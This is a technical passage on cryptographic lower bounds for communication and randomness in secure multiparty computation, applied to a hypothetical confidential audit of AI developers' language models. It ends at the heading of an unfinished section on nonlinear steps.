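Feige, Kilian and Naor's protocol for this task uses masks and a shift to hide the list, like the general protocol with one message each. In this example, A has four single-digit answers, and B wants C to read the answer to prompt 2. All additions are modulo 10.

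| Prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Random mask | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Masked answer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

1. A picks the four masks and a random shift, here 1, and sends them to B.
2. A moves the masked answers by the shift, so that the list starts with prompt 1, and sends C the list 1, 4, 8, 3.
3. B subtracts the shift from its prompt number and tells C to read position 1, counting from 0. It also sends the mask for prompt 2, which is 5.
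4. C finds a 4 at position 1 and subtracts 5. The result is −1, which is 9 modulo 10.

C doesn't know the shift, so position 1 could belong to any of the four prompts, and the masks hide the other three answers. B has seen only random numbers, and A has received nothing.

Data and colleagues proved that no perfectly secure protocol can send less on any of the three lines. They call a protocol communication-ideal if it reaches the minimum on all three at once.

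| Line | Minimum in bits |
|---|---|
| A–C | mk |
| B–C | k + log₂(m) |
| A–B | mk + log₂(m) |

The bound on the A–C line is the naive one, since A's list has an entropy of up to mk bits. For the B–C line, the proof switches to a distribution in which A's strings are almost always identical. The string that C receives then reveals all of A's input, which gives k bits of mutual information between that input and the result. B's number adds log₂(m) bits. The bound on the A–B line also requires the inequality for three parties, with identical strings in one term and independent strings in another. The two can be combined because the messages on the line follow the same distribution in both cases.

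With two strings, A and B together have 2k + 1 bits of input, but C's lines must carry at least 3k + 1 bits. This function is a specific example of such an excess, whereas Feige, Kilian and Naor had argued only that such functions exist, with a bound of 3n − 4 bits for two n-bit inputs. Data and colleagues also combined two lookups, one in each direction, into a function of two n-bit inputs for which C's lines must carry 3n − 1 bits, although its result is only n − 1 bits long.

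### What this means for the audit

Data and colleagues did not consider language models, so the following figures are inferences from their theorems. The general bounds depend on how many models the permitted tests could tell apart. Two sets of weights that get the same score on every possible list of prompts count as the same input, so the messages on A's lines don't need to differ between them.

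A can usually create such duplicates, for example by reordering the 10,000 units in a layer without changing any answer. But the order of the units accounts for only about 118,000 of the 1.6 billion bits in a block of 10,000 × 10,000 weights. If B may use any text as a prompt, most other differences between weights could probably affect the grade of some answer. In that case the minimum can reach the full 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

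A cannot reduce this by compressing its model. Trained weights follow patterns, but distribution switching requires the A–C line to have enough capacity for completely random weights. If the messages were shorter for a model that compresses well, their length would reveal something about the model to C.

Compression does work for data that C will learn anyway. In another of Data and colleagues' examples, B has a long series of one-bit records, and A decides whether C may read each one. C learns which records A has blocked, so A can send that list in compressed form. If A releases one record in ten, the A–C line carries only 0.57 bits per record.

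For the audit with unrestricted prompts, the minimum is then about 2 terabytes on the A–C line, 20 megabytes on the B–C line, and the sum of the two on the A–B line. The developers send almost exactly these amounts at the start of the 1988 protocol, when A and B hand out shares of their inputs, so they can hardly shorten that step under perfect security. Sending 2 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes 27 minutes, and A can use both of its lines at the same time.

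The bounds do not apply to the rest of the protocol, which in its simplest version brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁰ bytes. Better calculations with the same formulas could not change this, because for any function the formulas for the three lines add up to at most twice the size of the inputs plus three times the size of the result, or about 4 terabytes here. The formulas depend only on which inputs give which result, not on how many multiplications the computation takes.

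### Auditing with a public pool of prompts

The minimum is much lower if the prompts are public and only B's choice among them is secret. Suppose B picks one prompt from a public pool of a million, and C should receive the model's answer, which is 1,000 tokens (16,000 bits) long. Two models that give the same million answers count as the same input. A can therefore run its model on the whole pool, on its own servers and without any cryptography, and then use the table of answers as its input instead of the model.

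By the formulas for remote oblivious transfer, A has to send 2 gigabytes to C, which takes 1.6 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The A–B line has to carry 20 bits more than that, and B sends about 2 kilobytes to C. The table is a thousandth of the size of the model, and its size would not change if the model were ten times as large.

Running this lookup 10,000 times would be a poor way to compute a score over 10,000 prompts. Each of A's lines would carry 20 terabytes, and C would see all the answers. Since the pool is public, C could probably guess from the answers which prompts B had picked.

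A should therefore grade its own answers with the agreed rule and enter only a million grades, each 0 or 1. B enters a million numbers, with a 1 for each prompt it has picked and a 0 for the rest. The score is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The 1988 protocol computes this with very little communication, because each developer adds up its products before resharing the total. With 14-bit numbers, the shares take up 7 megabytes altogether, less than the 20 megabytes B would have to send A in an ordinary audit without secrecy.

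The saving weakens the test, however, because A knows every prompt that B might use. A could train on the whole pool before the audit or have a better model write the answers. The protocol would not detect either, because it never runs A's model and so cannot check its fingerprint against that of the model customers use.

A still does not know which prompts count, but this secrecy helps only if A cannot prepare for all of them. Because 99% of each pool would be decoys, polishing 10,000 answers by hand would cover only about 100 of B's 10,000 prompts that count. B could therefore publish the pool a few hours before A has to enter its table, which might give A enough time to run the prompts but not to train on them. B would need a new pool for every audit.

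This method suits large sets of harmless questions, such as multiple-choice tests, but is useless for prompts that are dangerous in themselves, because B would have to publish them.

B can also cheat actively. In the lookup above, C would get a 0 if B sent 4 as the mask instead of 5, although none of A's answers is 0. *Information-Theoretically Secure Three-Party Computation with One Corrupted Party* (2012) notes that the general protocols of 1988 also give three parties no guarantee against an active cheater. Data and colleagues expect their lower bounds to hold for most functions under active corruption, since a protocol that withstands active cheating usually withstands passive snooping too. But they say it would take entirely new techniques to show that protection against active cheating requires more communication.

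### The price of randomness

The bounds on communication also give bounds on randomness. The messages between A and B follow the same distribution whatever the inputs, so only random choices can make them vary. The three parties together therefore need at least as many random bits as the entropy of those messages.

For the lookup, this is mk + log₂(m) bits, exactly as many as A uses for its masks and the shift. With the public pool and full answers, A needs 2 gigabytes of random numbers. The audit with unrestricted prompts needs at least 2 terabytes. A hardware generator that produces one gigabit per second would take 16 seconds for the pool and about four and a half hours for the unrestricted audit. Even the unrestricted audit's random numbers would fit on a single disk, so they are a minor requirement compared with the others.

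Under perfect security, the theorem rules out using a pseudorandom generator to shorten A's message to B. With a generator, A could send B a 32-byte seed instead of 2 gigabytes of masks, and B could compute the masks from the seed, but the secrecy would be only computational, as with the incident counts. This would also reduce communication only on the A–B line, since A would still have to send C the masked table.

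The amount of randomness needed to compute AND is not known in general. For three parties who may talk back and forth, Data and colleagues' lower bound is 1.826 bits and the protocol uses 2.585, the same figures as for the A–B line. Dittmer and Ostrovsky note in *On Randomness Complexity of 1-Private Protocols* that the exact amount is still unknown for more than two answers, even if only one party snoops. If C instead learns how many said yes, log₂(3) random bits are enough, and Data and colleagues proved that no protocol can use fewer.

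### When a vanishing error reduces the communication

Data and colleagues also studied asymptotic security, where the parties process a long series of inputs drawn independently from a known probability distribution. The parties accept an error and a leak that both shrink towards zero as the series gets longer. Some of the bounds for perfect security do not hold in this setting.

Suppose A and B have each labelled the same million answers as safe or unsafe, and C should learn only which labels differ. A and B each mark half of the answers as unsafe, and they disagree on 2% of all the answers. Perfect security requires at least one bit per label, or 125 kilobytes, on every line. Asymptotic security requires only the entropy of the result, which is 0.14 bits per label, or 18 kilobytes.

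The saving is possible because C can still compare A's and B's labels after they compress them. For example, suppose A and B label seven answers and disagree on at most one. Each developer writes the numbers of the answers it labeled unsafe in binary and takes their XOR.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 4, 6, 7 |
| XOR of their numbers | 011 | 100 |
| After XOR with the shared mask 101 | 110 | 001 |

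C takes the XOR of the two messages, 110 and 001, and gets 111, which is 7 in binary, so the developers disagree about answer 7. Each message is three bits long instead of seven. But if A and B had disagreed about answers 1 and 2, C would have got 3 and wrongly concluded that they disagreed about answer 3. With long lists and a suitable code, such errors can be made arbitrarily rare if the labels follow the expected distribution.

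The lower bound fails because distribution switching assumes that a protocol is correct and secret for every possible input. This protocol works only for typical inputs, so a bound calculated with unusual labels does not apply to it. A's two lines also no longer reveal A's whole input; in the example, they reveal three bits about seven labels.

This helps little with the weights in the audit, because the audit involves one model rather than a long series of independent ones, and nobody knows the probability distribution the trained weights come from. A developer could also deliberately choose an unusual input to cause an error.

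Statistical security is stricter, because errors and leaks must be negligible for every input. Data and colleagues state in their conference paper that all of its bounds extend to statistical security. The developers must therefore still send the 2 terabytes, even if they accept a one-in-a-trillion risk of an error or leak.

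## 2019 to 2022: bounds that grow with the number of developers

In the second version of the audit, five or seven developers each bring a model. Under the 1988 protocol, each developer sends every other developer a share as large as its model, so the traffic grows with the square of the number of developers. Without secrecy, they could all send their models to one developer, and the traffic would grow only in proportion to their number. Damgård, Larsen and Nielsen (2019), in *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistically Secure MPC, with or without Preprocessing*, proved that the faster growth is unavoidable for some functions. Their theorem assumes only passive collusion and holds for statistical security, so accepting a tiny risk of errors and leaks does not avoid this growth.

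### One server must send its whole database

The proof starts with private information retrieval (PIR). Suppose A holds a database of I bits, and B wants to read one of them without A learning which. B may learn the other bits too, so A could simply send everything. Damgård and colleagues show that no perfectly secure protocol does better, because anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the entire database from the transcript:

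1. To find the bit at position 5, go through all the random choices B might have made. Look for one with which B would have sent exactly the messages in the transcript while asking for position 5.
2. Such a choice must exist, whatever position B really asked for. Otherwise A, who has the same transcript, could rule out position 5.
3. Work out which bit B would have read in that case. The protocol never makes errors, so this is the bit at position 5.
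4. Do the same for every other position.

If the database is random, the transcript must therefore average at least I bits. With statistical security, the recovery can fail with negligible probability, which lowers the minimum by a negligible amount.

Under computational security, step 2 fails. With FHE, B's request is an encrypted position, and an encryption of 9 is not also an encryption of 5, so the search for position 5 finds nothing. The same search would tell A that B did not ask for position 5, but A lacks the computing power to run it. The transcript determines only the bit that B asked for, so it can be short. A hash function cannot replace FHE here. Hoover and colleagues note that if an idealised hash function is the only cryptography, no single-server PIR protocol sends less than the database.

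### Learning one bit can take two terabytes

Now suppose A and B each hold a string of I bits, and C learns their inner product, which is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. If A's string is 1011 and B's is 0010, they share a 1 only at the third position, so C gets a 1. Language models mostly compute inner products of numbers longer than one bit, and the proof works for those too.

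When B enters a string with a single 1, as in this example, the result is A's bit at that position. B and C together can therefore read any bit of A's string without A learning which, so they are running a PIR protocol with A as the server. By the result about PIR, the messages on all three lines determine A's entire string. As in the naive bounds of Data and colleagues, the A–C line must supply whatever B cannot learn. Here that is the whole string, because B receives no result. With x for A's string, this is

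H(A–C) ≥ H(x | A–B, B–C) − H(x | A–B, B–C, A–C) = I − 0 = I.

If the strings are 2 terabytes long, C must exchange at least 2 terabytes with A to learn one bit. This holds even if A and B trust C completely, since the proof uses only their secrecy from each other. Encryption would also undermine this step, because A could send B its whole string encrypted, and the messages on B's lines would then determine the string.

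For three parties and perfect security, the naive bounds already gave the same minimum. Damgård and colleagues chose inner products because these can be divided among more parties.

### Five developers and a secret request

Suppose a protocol protects five developers against any two colluders. A and D hold the two halves of one long string, B and E hold the two halves of another, and C learns the inner product of the two strings. Each half is I bits long. If A and D merged into one company and B and E into another, the same protocol would protect each company from the other, and each would hold a string of 2I bits. By the three-party result, C must exchange at least 2I bits, or 4 terabytes if each half is 2 terabytes. With n = 2t + 1 developers, C must exchange at least tI bits.

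This alone does not mean that secrecy requires more communication, because the other four developers would send C 8 terabytes even without it. Damgård and colleagues therefore change the function so that every developer has to communicate as much as a recipient. Each developer now also enters a secret bit, 1 if it wants the result and 0 if it doesn't, and those that enter 0 always receive 0. A developer could have a good reason to hide its request. For example, asking whether a newly discovered flaw affects certain models may suggest that the developer has had a problem.

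Suppose only A asks, and A's and B's strings are all zeros. D's and E's strings can still be anything. Treating C and D as one party and B and E as another gives a three-party protocol for strings of I bits, with A as the recipient. A must therefore exchange at least 2 terabytes.

Now suppose all the strings contain only zeros, so the inner product is 0. A receives a 0 whether or not it asks, and nobody else's result changes either. The others can see how much data A exchanges with them but must not be able to tell whether A asked, so A must exchange 2 terabytes even if it doesn't ask. The same applies to every other developer.

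In general, each developer must exchange at least (t − 1)I bits. Summing over n developers counts every message twice, once for the sender and once for the receiver, so the total is at least n(t − 1)I/2 bits, minus a negligible amount. The table compares this bound with sending all inputs openly to the one developer that has none, and with the 1988 protocol, where developers share their inputs and then add up their products locally.

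| Developers | Colluders | Proven minimum | Sending inputs openly | 1988 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 TB | 4 TB | 8 TB |
| 5 | 2 | 5 TB | 8 TB | 32 TB |
| 7 | 3 | 14 TB | 12 TB | 72 TB |
| 9 | 4 | 27 TB | 16 TB | 128 TB |
| 21 | 10 | 189 TB | 40 TB | 800 TB |

The minimum for three developers comes out as zero only because of the last step, and the recipient must still exchange at least 2 terabytes. The proof counts only one of the recipient's two lines, so by this formula secrecy provably requires more communication than openness only with seven or more developers. Swapping the roles of A and B shows that the other line must carry just as much. This doubles the minimum to 10 terabytes for five developers and 28 for seven, so secrecy provably requires more communication with five developers too.

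The 1988 protocol still sends two to three times the doubled minimum. Damgård and colleagues were interested in how communication grows, and in that respect the two match because both are proportional to n²I. For single bits, they had to improve the protocol slightly because Shamir's scheme needs arithmetic with more than n numbers, which makes each share longer than the bit it hides. They encoded many bits as one large number so that a single multiplication multiplies all the corresponding bits.

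The bound depends on the requests being secret. If everyone knows that only C will receive the result, the proof shows only that C must exchange a lot of data, not that the others must exchange as much with one another. Rivals who agree openly on the recipients may therefore need to communicate less, although the theorem doesn't provide a protocol for this.

### Fewer colluders allow smaller shares

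Developers can also reduce communication by guarding against fewer colluders. With packed secret sharing, one curve hides several secrets. In the example below, which again uses arithmetic modulo 7, five developers guard against a single snoop. Each curve has one secret at X = 0 and another at X = 6, and the developers hold the values at X = 1 to X = 5.

| | Secret at 0 | Secret at 6 | A | B | C | D | E |
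|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + X + 4X² | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 + 4X + 2X² | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Each developer multiplies its two shares, and the results lie on a curve that contains both products, 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5. It takes five points to determine this curve. A single share reveals nothing about the secrets it came from, because for every possible pair of secrets, exactly one curve of the type used for sharing passes through both the pair and the share. But two developers who pool their shares can rule out most pairs.

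For the inner product with 2-terabyte strings, packing two numbers into each curve cuts the traffic from 32 to 16 terabytes. But five developers hardly need packing if only one of them might be a snoop, because three of those with inputs can run the ordinary protocol for all five with 18 terabytes of traffic.

Larger groups can save more communication by guarding against fewer colluders. When n developers each have an input of I bits and guard against t colluders, Damgård and colleagues prove that they must exchange at least ntI/(2s) bits, where s = n − 2t. Packing achieves this minimum up to a constant factor. For simplicity, the proof assumes that s is even and divides n. Twelve developers with 2 terabytes each must therefore exchange at least 30 terabytes to guard against five colluders, 12 terabytes to guard against four, and 6 terabytes to guard against three.

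The theorem also limits what packing can achieve in very large groups. Researchers already knew how to keep total communication roughly proportional to the number of gates, whatever the number of parties, if the share of colluders stays a fixed margin below half, for example at 49% or less. Damgård and colleagues show that no protocol can do this for every circuit if the margin shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A handful of AI companies can't adjust the margin by a percentage point, because they can only choose between guarding against one partner or two.

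### What a dealer can save

Randomness dealt in advance removes the need for an honest majority, but the PIR argument still applies. Suppose a dealer gives A and B related random data before they run a PIR protocol. B could instead generate both sets and send A its set, because PIR has to keep secrets only from A. That would be a PIR protocol without a dealer, so A's random data and the transcript together determine the database. But A's random data contains no information about the database, because the dealer never saw the database. All I bits must therefore come from the transcript.

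Damgård and colleagues use this to prove a bound for developers who fear that all the others might collude. Each developer enters a string of I bits, a number, and a secret choice of whether to see the result. The XOR of the numbers gives a position in the joined strings, and the developers who chose to see the result learn the bit at that position. If the others' numbers are fixed at zero, any one developer acts as a PIR reader and the rest act as the server, so that developer must exchange (n − 1)I bits. Five developers with 2 terabytes each must exchange at least 20 terabytes in total to look up one bit, whereas a few hundred bits would be enough without secrecy.

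The bound has the right order of magnitude if the dealer may hand out infeasibly large tables, because the one-time truth tables of Ishai and colleagues generalise to n parties. With a threshold of t = n − s, the minimum communication falls to the order of ntI/s bits.

In this argument, the dealt data must not depend on the database. Hoover and colleagues point out that if A may instead compute hints from its database and give them to B in advance, one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) are enough for PIR with less communication than the size of the database. Secrecy is then only computational.

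An honest majority can produce the related random data without a dealer, but doing so takes a lot of communication. A common type of this data is oblivious linear evaluation (OLE), in which one party gets random numbers s and u, and another gets r and v, such that s × r = u + v. Two parties can build a Beaver triple from two OLEs. Song and Ye (2025) proved in *Honest Majority MPC with Õ(|C|) Communication in Minicrypt* that if n = 2t + 1, preparing N OLEs with statistical security takes communication on the order of N × n numbers.

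They derived this from the inner-product bound. Given enough OLEs, Song and Ye's protocol can evaluate a large circuit with communication proportional to the number of gates and almost independent of the number of parties. If the parties could also prepare the OLEs with that little communication, they could compute inner products with less communication than the 2019 theorem allows. An outside dealer can therefore reduce a large group's communication by a factor of about n, which the group cannot do on its own.

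Developers with an honest majority can avoid this growth if they are willing to rely on a hash function. Song and Ye start with a few oblivious transfers, in which one party reads one of another's two messages without revealing which. They use the hash function to produce many more transfers from these, then convert them into OLEs. The communication per gate doesn't depend on the number of parties, but it does grow with the length of the numbers and the desired security level, both of which must be dozens of bits or more. The method therefore reduces communication only when the parties far outnumber the leading AI companies.

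In 2026, Hoover and colleagues found a protocol that computes inner products, and other functions with a single layer of multiplications, using communication proportional to the number of gates. They also proved that no protocol with an honest majority and a hash function can generally use less. Their protocol only suits small groups, because its communication grows exponentially with the number of parties.

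Perfect security against active cheating also limits how little data a dealer can provide. *Scalable Secure Multiparty Computation with Perfect Security from Preprocessing* (Song and Ye, 2025) considers protocols in which cheaters might stop the computation but can never falsify it. To compute the inner product of two lists of m numbers, the parties must either communicate on the order of m × n numbers or receive on the order of m numbers from the dealer. A short random seed from the dealer would therefore not avoid the larger communication.

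### Which functions are expensive

The 2019 proof works for inner products because they contain PIR, which many other functions don't. *More Communication Lower Bounds for Information-Theoretic MPC* (Damgård, Li and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a bound for any function f, if each developer can again secretly choose whether to learn the result of f. The bound applies to perfect security against t passive colluders among n = 2t + 1 developers.

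The bound depends on how much the inputs of t developers can matter to a recipient. To measure this, one lists the results for every possible input of the remaining developers. The entropy of this list, when the t inputs are random, is what Damgård and colleagues call functional entropy. For developer i, the quantity H*(i) is the highest functional entropy of any t developers other than i. The total communication is then at least

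½ × (H*(1) + H*(2) + … + H*(n)) bits.

The recipient's lines to those t developers must again carry this much because the other t developers must not learn it. The table shows the results for five developers guarding against two colluders. Each developer enters a random 32-bit number, except in the inner product, where one has no input.

| Function | H* for each developer | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
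| Inner product | 64 bits | 160 bits |
| Ranking | about 63 bits | about 158 bits |
| XOR | 32 bits | 80 bits |

In the ranking, each developer learns only the place of its own number, so the five could find out whose model has the lowest loss without revealing their losses. The ranking depends on which two numbers the other developers entered but not on who entered which, and this saves one bit. XOR requires less communication because only the XOR of the two numbers matters. The minimum for XOR is not very informative because each developer would have to communicate its number anyway.

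These totals are tiny, but they become large when the inputs are models. Suppose each of five developers may secretly pick another developer's model and a list of prompts, and learn the model's score on them. If the permitted prompts can distinguish nearly all models, any two models together can contribute 4 terabytes to H*. The minimum is then 10 terabytes for five developers and 21 for seven. If all the prompts come from a short public list, H* is much smaller, because the developers can enter tables of grades instead of their models.

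### Fixing the models before choosing the tests

The 2021 paper also has a bound for perfect security against active cheating, which requires n to be at least 3t + 1. The bound is for a two-phase computation, much like an audit in which developers must submit their models before anyone chooses the tests. In the first phase, each developer enters a string, and everyone gets a confirmation. In the second, each enters a number. All developers then learn the sum of these numbers modulo the total length of the strings, and the bit at that position in the joined strings.

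With four developers and one cheater, D has to exchange at least as many bits in the first phase as A's string contains. The proof again compares what different developers have seen:

1. B's messages from the first phase reveal nothing about A's model, because B might be the cheater and there is no result yet.
2. B's and D's messages together must determine A's model. Suppose instead that they fit both an old model and a new one. A might then enter the old model honestly, while C later lies and acts as if A had entered the new one. Or A might enter the new model and later act as if it had entered the old one, while C is honest. The second phase can run in exactly the same way in both cases. But the correct bit comes from the old model in one case and from the new model in the other, so the protocol sometimes gives a wrong result.
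3. D's messages must therefore supply everything about the model that B's messages do not.

If A's model takes up 2 terabytes, D must exchange at least 2 terabytes, even if D has no model of its own. For larger groups in which everyone enters I bits, Damgård and colleagues group the developers as in the 2019 proof to show that each must exchange at least tI bits, so the total is at least ntI/2 bits. With 2 terabytes per developer, the minimum total is 4 terabytes for four developers (t = 1) and 14 terabytes for seven (t = 2). If there are fewer potential cheaters, packed sharing again saves about as much as any method can.

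With statistical security, A, B and C can run a protocol that tolerates one cheater with a negligible chance of error, as long as they can broadcast messages. D then only has to help with the broadcasts and share its own input, so its traffic does not depend on the length of A's string. Accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk of error cuts D's traffic by nearly 2 terabytes, which seems well worth it.

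The proof needs the two phases because A must commit to a model before anyone picks a position. Damgård and colleagues leave open whether the bound also holds when all inputs are submitted at the same time. This hardly matters for an audit, since the developers should insist on fixing the models first anyway.

### How many random bits a group needs

Randomness requirements also grow with the number of colluders, but they remain negligible for simple functions. Goyal, Ishai and Song proved in *Tight Bounds on the Randomness Complexity of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) that computing the XOR of n bits with perfect security against t passive colluders takes at least t(t + 1)/2 random bits in total, if t is at most n − 2. Five developers who guard against three colluders need at least 6 random bits. The previous lower bound grew only in proportion to t, although the number of random bits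 used in the best known protocol grew roughly with t².

Goyal and colleagues count how many sets of messages one developer could exchange while everyone's input stays the same. That developer's messages and the result together determine its input bit, but any t of the messages must reveal nothing about the bit, because t colluders may have seen them.

Suppose for simplicity that each message is one bit. At least one message must vary from run to run, or the messages would reveal the input. Fixing that message at either 0 or 1 leaves a set of messages that still hides the input from anyone who sees t − 1 of them. Repeating this step t times gives at least 2^t possible combinations of messages. Once the first developer's messages are fixed, the second still has at least 2^(t−1) possible combinations, the third 2^(t−2), and so on. Multiplying these gives at least 2^(t(t+1)/2) combinations, and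 only random bits can produce that many.

Growth with t² is also unavoidable for AND, majority votes, and any other yes-or-no function whose result can vary but depends only on how many inputs are 1. Adding outside helpers who have no inputs does not change this. Statistical security makes the growth avoidable because a large group can again use a small random committee, but a committee of about 40 members saves random bits only if the whole group is much larger.

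Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2019) showed in *Lower and Upper Bounds on the Randomness Complexity of Private Computations of AND* that one random bit is not enough to compute AND privately against a single snoop. They also lowered the upper limit of 73 bits implied by earlier work. In 2026, Dittmer and Ostrovsky reduced the upper limit to 5 bits for groups of six or more.

Dittmer and Ostrovsky also proved that two random bits are sufficient for any circuit, given enough helpers. The three-party audit needs at least 2 terabytes of randomness because B and C each see data about the whole model, whereas each helper in the new protocol takes part in only one gate and so sees very little. The protocol needs seven helpers for every AND gate and three for every XOR gate. An audit would need more than 10^19 helpers, so storing the random numbers on a disk is more practical.

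### Circuits much larger than their inputs

Damgård and colleagues summarised their 2019 result by stating that for any number g, some circuit with g gates requires communication on the order of n × g bits. They emphasise that their circuits are "very 'flat'", meaning hardly larger than their inputs, so the proof shows that communication must grow with n times the size of the inputs. It doesn't show that the audit's 10^19 multiplications had to cause traffic in proportion, because the audit uses each weight 10 million times, whereas an inner product uses each number in the two strings only once. Song and Ye likewise point out that the proof doesn't rule out protocols whose communication is proportional to n times the input size but grows more slowly than n times the number of gates.

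For five developers with 2-terabyte models, the bounds therefore come to about 10 terabytes. If the five ran the audit one multiplication at a time and sent 20 two-byte numbers for each multiplication, they would send 4 × 10^20 bytes, 40 million times as much.

The 2021 paper argues that large circuits might also require a lot of communication. General MPC protocols are methods for turning any circuit into a protocol, and the known methods treat every circuit in the same way. Since they must communicate a lot for flat circuits, a method that communicated less for larger ones would have to exploit their structure, which would make it very different from anything known. But this is only an observation about existing methods, and language models have a great deal of structure to exploit. For example, adding up products before resharing them reduces communication.

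Hoover and colleagues explain why a higher bound is hard to prove. Their protocol shows that, for small groups with an honest majority and a hash function, functions with one layer of multiplications cannot lead to a higher bound. Researchers would have to use functions with more layers, and proofs about those encounter old unsolved problems about circuit depth.

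## 2016 to 2026: the cost of each multiplication and of each token

The lower bounds so far mostly concern what the developers must send to bring their inputs into the computation. A sends this data once per audit, however many prompts B has. Practical protocols with unconditional secrecy then send further messages for each multiplication. In 2016, Damgård, Nielsen, Polychroniadou and Michael Raskin proved that these messages are unavoidable for a class of protocols that, at the time, included every known protocol efficient enough for large circuits.

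### Every multiplication needs messages

A gate-by-gate protocol starts with secret-shared inputs and works through the circuit one gate at a time. At each multiplication, the parties run a subprotocol that turns random shares of two numbers into random shares of their product. If they opened the new shares, they would learn nothing about the two numbers except their product. The 1988 protocols and those based on Beaver triples work this way.

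Without that last requirement, the parties could multiply without sending any messages. Each could simply keep its shares of both numbers, since the parties' shares together determine the product. But opening those shares would also reveal the two numbers.

Damgård and colleagues showed that if t of the parties may collude passively and the rest are honest, at least 2t + 1 parties must send or receive something at each multiplication:

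1. Suppose that only 2t parties communicate. A and B, who each have a secret number, share their numbers among these parties. A plays t of the parties and B plays the other t.
2. They run the multiplication and then show each other their shares of the result. These 2t shares are enough to restore the product.
3. Each of them has seen only what t colluding parties would see, so neither has learned anything except the product.
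4. A and B have therefore multiplied two secret numbers without help. For single bits, multiplication is AND, which two parties cannot compute with unconditional secrecy.

With three developers, all three must take part in every multiplication, which requires at least two messages of at least one bit each. The audit's 10^19 multiplications therefore require at least 2.5 × 10^18 bytes of communication, more than a million times the size of A's model. With n developers, the communication is at least on the order of n bits per multiplication. If the protocol processes the gates in circuit order, the number of rounds (exchanges that have to wait for earlier ones) is also at least proportional to the length of the longest chain of multiplications.

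The bound does not grow with the length of the numbers because the parties may use any secret-sharing scheme, even a different one at each gate, and may have unlimited computing power. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If the parties share the exponents, they can multiply by adding them locally and need messages only to keep track of whether a number is 0, so long numbers take no more communication than short ones. This method would work poorly for language models, though, because adding two numbers is difficult when the parties hold only shares of their exponents.

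Packed secret sharing can help by processing many multiplications at once, but it needs extra honest parties. Damgård and colleagues proved that when n = 2t + 1, every party must do local work on the order of the number of multiplications, even if they are batched. An outside institute that runs one of the servers therefore can't avoid a heavy computing load in such protocols.

Their communication result for batches is more limited, covering only a fixed number of parties and schemes like Shamir's, in which each share is a single number. The proof uses the fact that the product of two random numbers is 0 more often than any other value. Different parties' shares of the product are therefore slightly related, and only messages can have created that relation. It amounts to 0.19 bits per multiplication for single bits, but less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit for 16-bit numbers. *Lower bounds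 on communication for multiparty computation of multiple «AND» instances* (Raskin, 2017) extended the result for three parties to a wider range of sharing schemes.

Dealing randomness in advance does not remove the need to communicate either. If all but one of the parties may collude and the shares of each number add up to it, as with Beaver triples, all n parties must communicate at every multiplication. Suppose one party could stay silent. Two parties, A and B, could then run the protocol between them, with B playing the silent party and A playing all the others. They could multiply their numbers without sending any message that reveals anything about the dealt data, so they could reuse the same data for as many multiplications as they liked. This is impossible, because Winkler and Wullschleger had already proved that every further multiplication requires more dealt data.

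The theorem does not apply to other designs. One-time truth tables and FHE need no messages for individual gates, and Couteau's protocol for layered circuits, published three years later, needs them only at some layers. Damgård and colleagues call it "an open and probably very hard problem" whether efficient protocols with unconditional secrecy must communicate in proportion to circuit size.

### Matrix products

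Most of a language model's multiplications occur in matrix products, where each output is a long sum of products. As in the 1988 protocol, the developers can add up their products locally and treat the whole sum as one multiplication gate. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used this method in the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters under MPC.

PUMA splits each number into three random pieces that add up to it. A holds the first and second pieces, B the second and third, and C the third and first. To multiply two numbers, the developers need the products of all nine pairs of pieces, and each developer can compute three of them alone.

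Suppose a unit in the model has weights 2 and 1 and receives the values 3 and 4, with all arithmetic done modulo 7. Its output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. The pieces of the first weight are 1, 3 and 5, and those of the value 3 are 4, 2 and 4. A's part of the first product is then 1 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18, which is 4 modulo 7. The table shows the remaining steps.

| | A | B | C | Total modulo 7 |
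|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of 2 × 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Part of 1 × 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of both parts | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Random mask | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Masked number | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Each developer sends its masked number to one neighbour, so each again holds two of three pieces. They send three numbers in total, whether the sum has two products or 16,384.

The masks have to add up to 0. In practice, each pair of developers derives them from a short shared seed, which makes the secrecy computational. Truly random masks would make this step unconditionally secure, but the developers would also have to send each other the random numbers, which would double the traffic.

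The saving is very large for a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Systems like PUMA compute with 64-bit (8-byte) numbers so that products don't overflow. If each developer sent one such number for each of the 10^12 multiplications per token, it would send 8 terabytes per token.

This estimate counts outputs instead, assuming 100 layers of 16,384 units and ten outputs per unit in each layer. Ten outputs per unit allows for the several matrices in a layer, some of which have more outputs than the layer has units. The total is 16.4 million outputs, so each developer sends 131 megabytes per token, about 61,000 times less.

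These dimensions are too small for a trillion-parameter model. If every output is a sum over 16,384 inputs, the model has only 0.27 trillion parameters. With 100 layers, it would need about 32,000 units per layer to reach a trillion, and each developer would then send about 250 megabytes per token. The traffic only doubles while the model becomes almost four times as large, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width and the number of outputs grows in proportion to the width.

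At 131 megabytes per token, each developer sends 1.3 petabytes for the audit's 10 million tokens, or 3.9 petabytes for all three. The argument of Damgård and colleagues also applies to sums, because two parties who could compute a sum of products could compute a single product by setting the other terms to zero. A protocol that finishes each output separately therefore needs at least two bits per output, or 41 terabytes for the whole audit. The three-party protocol uses 192 bits per output, about a hundred times the proven minimum for this design.

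### Nonlinear steps and delay

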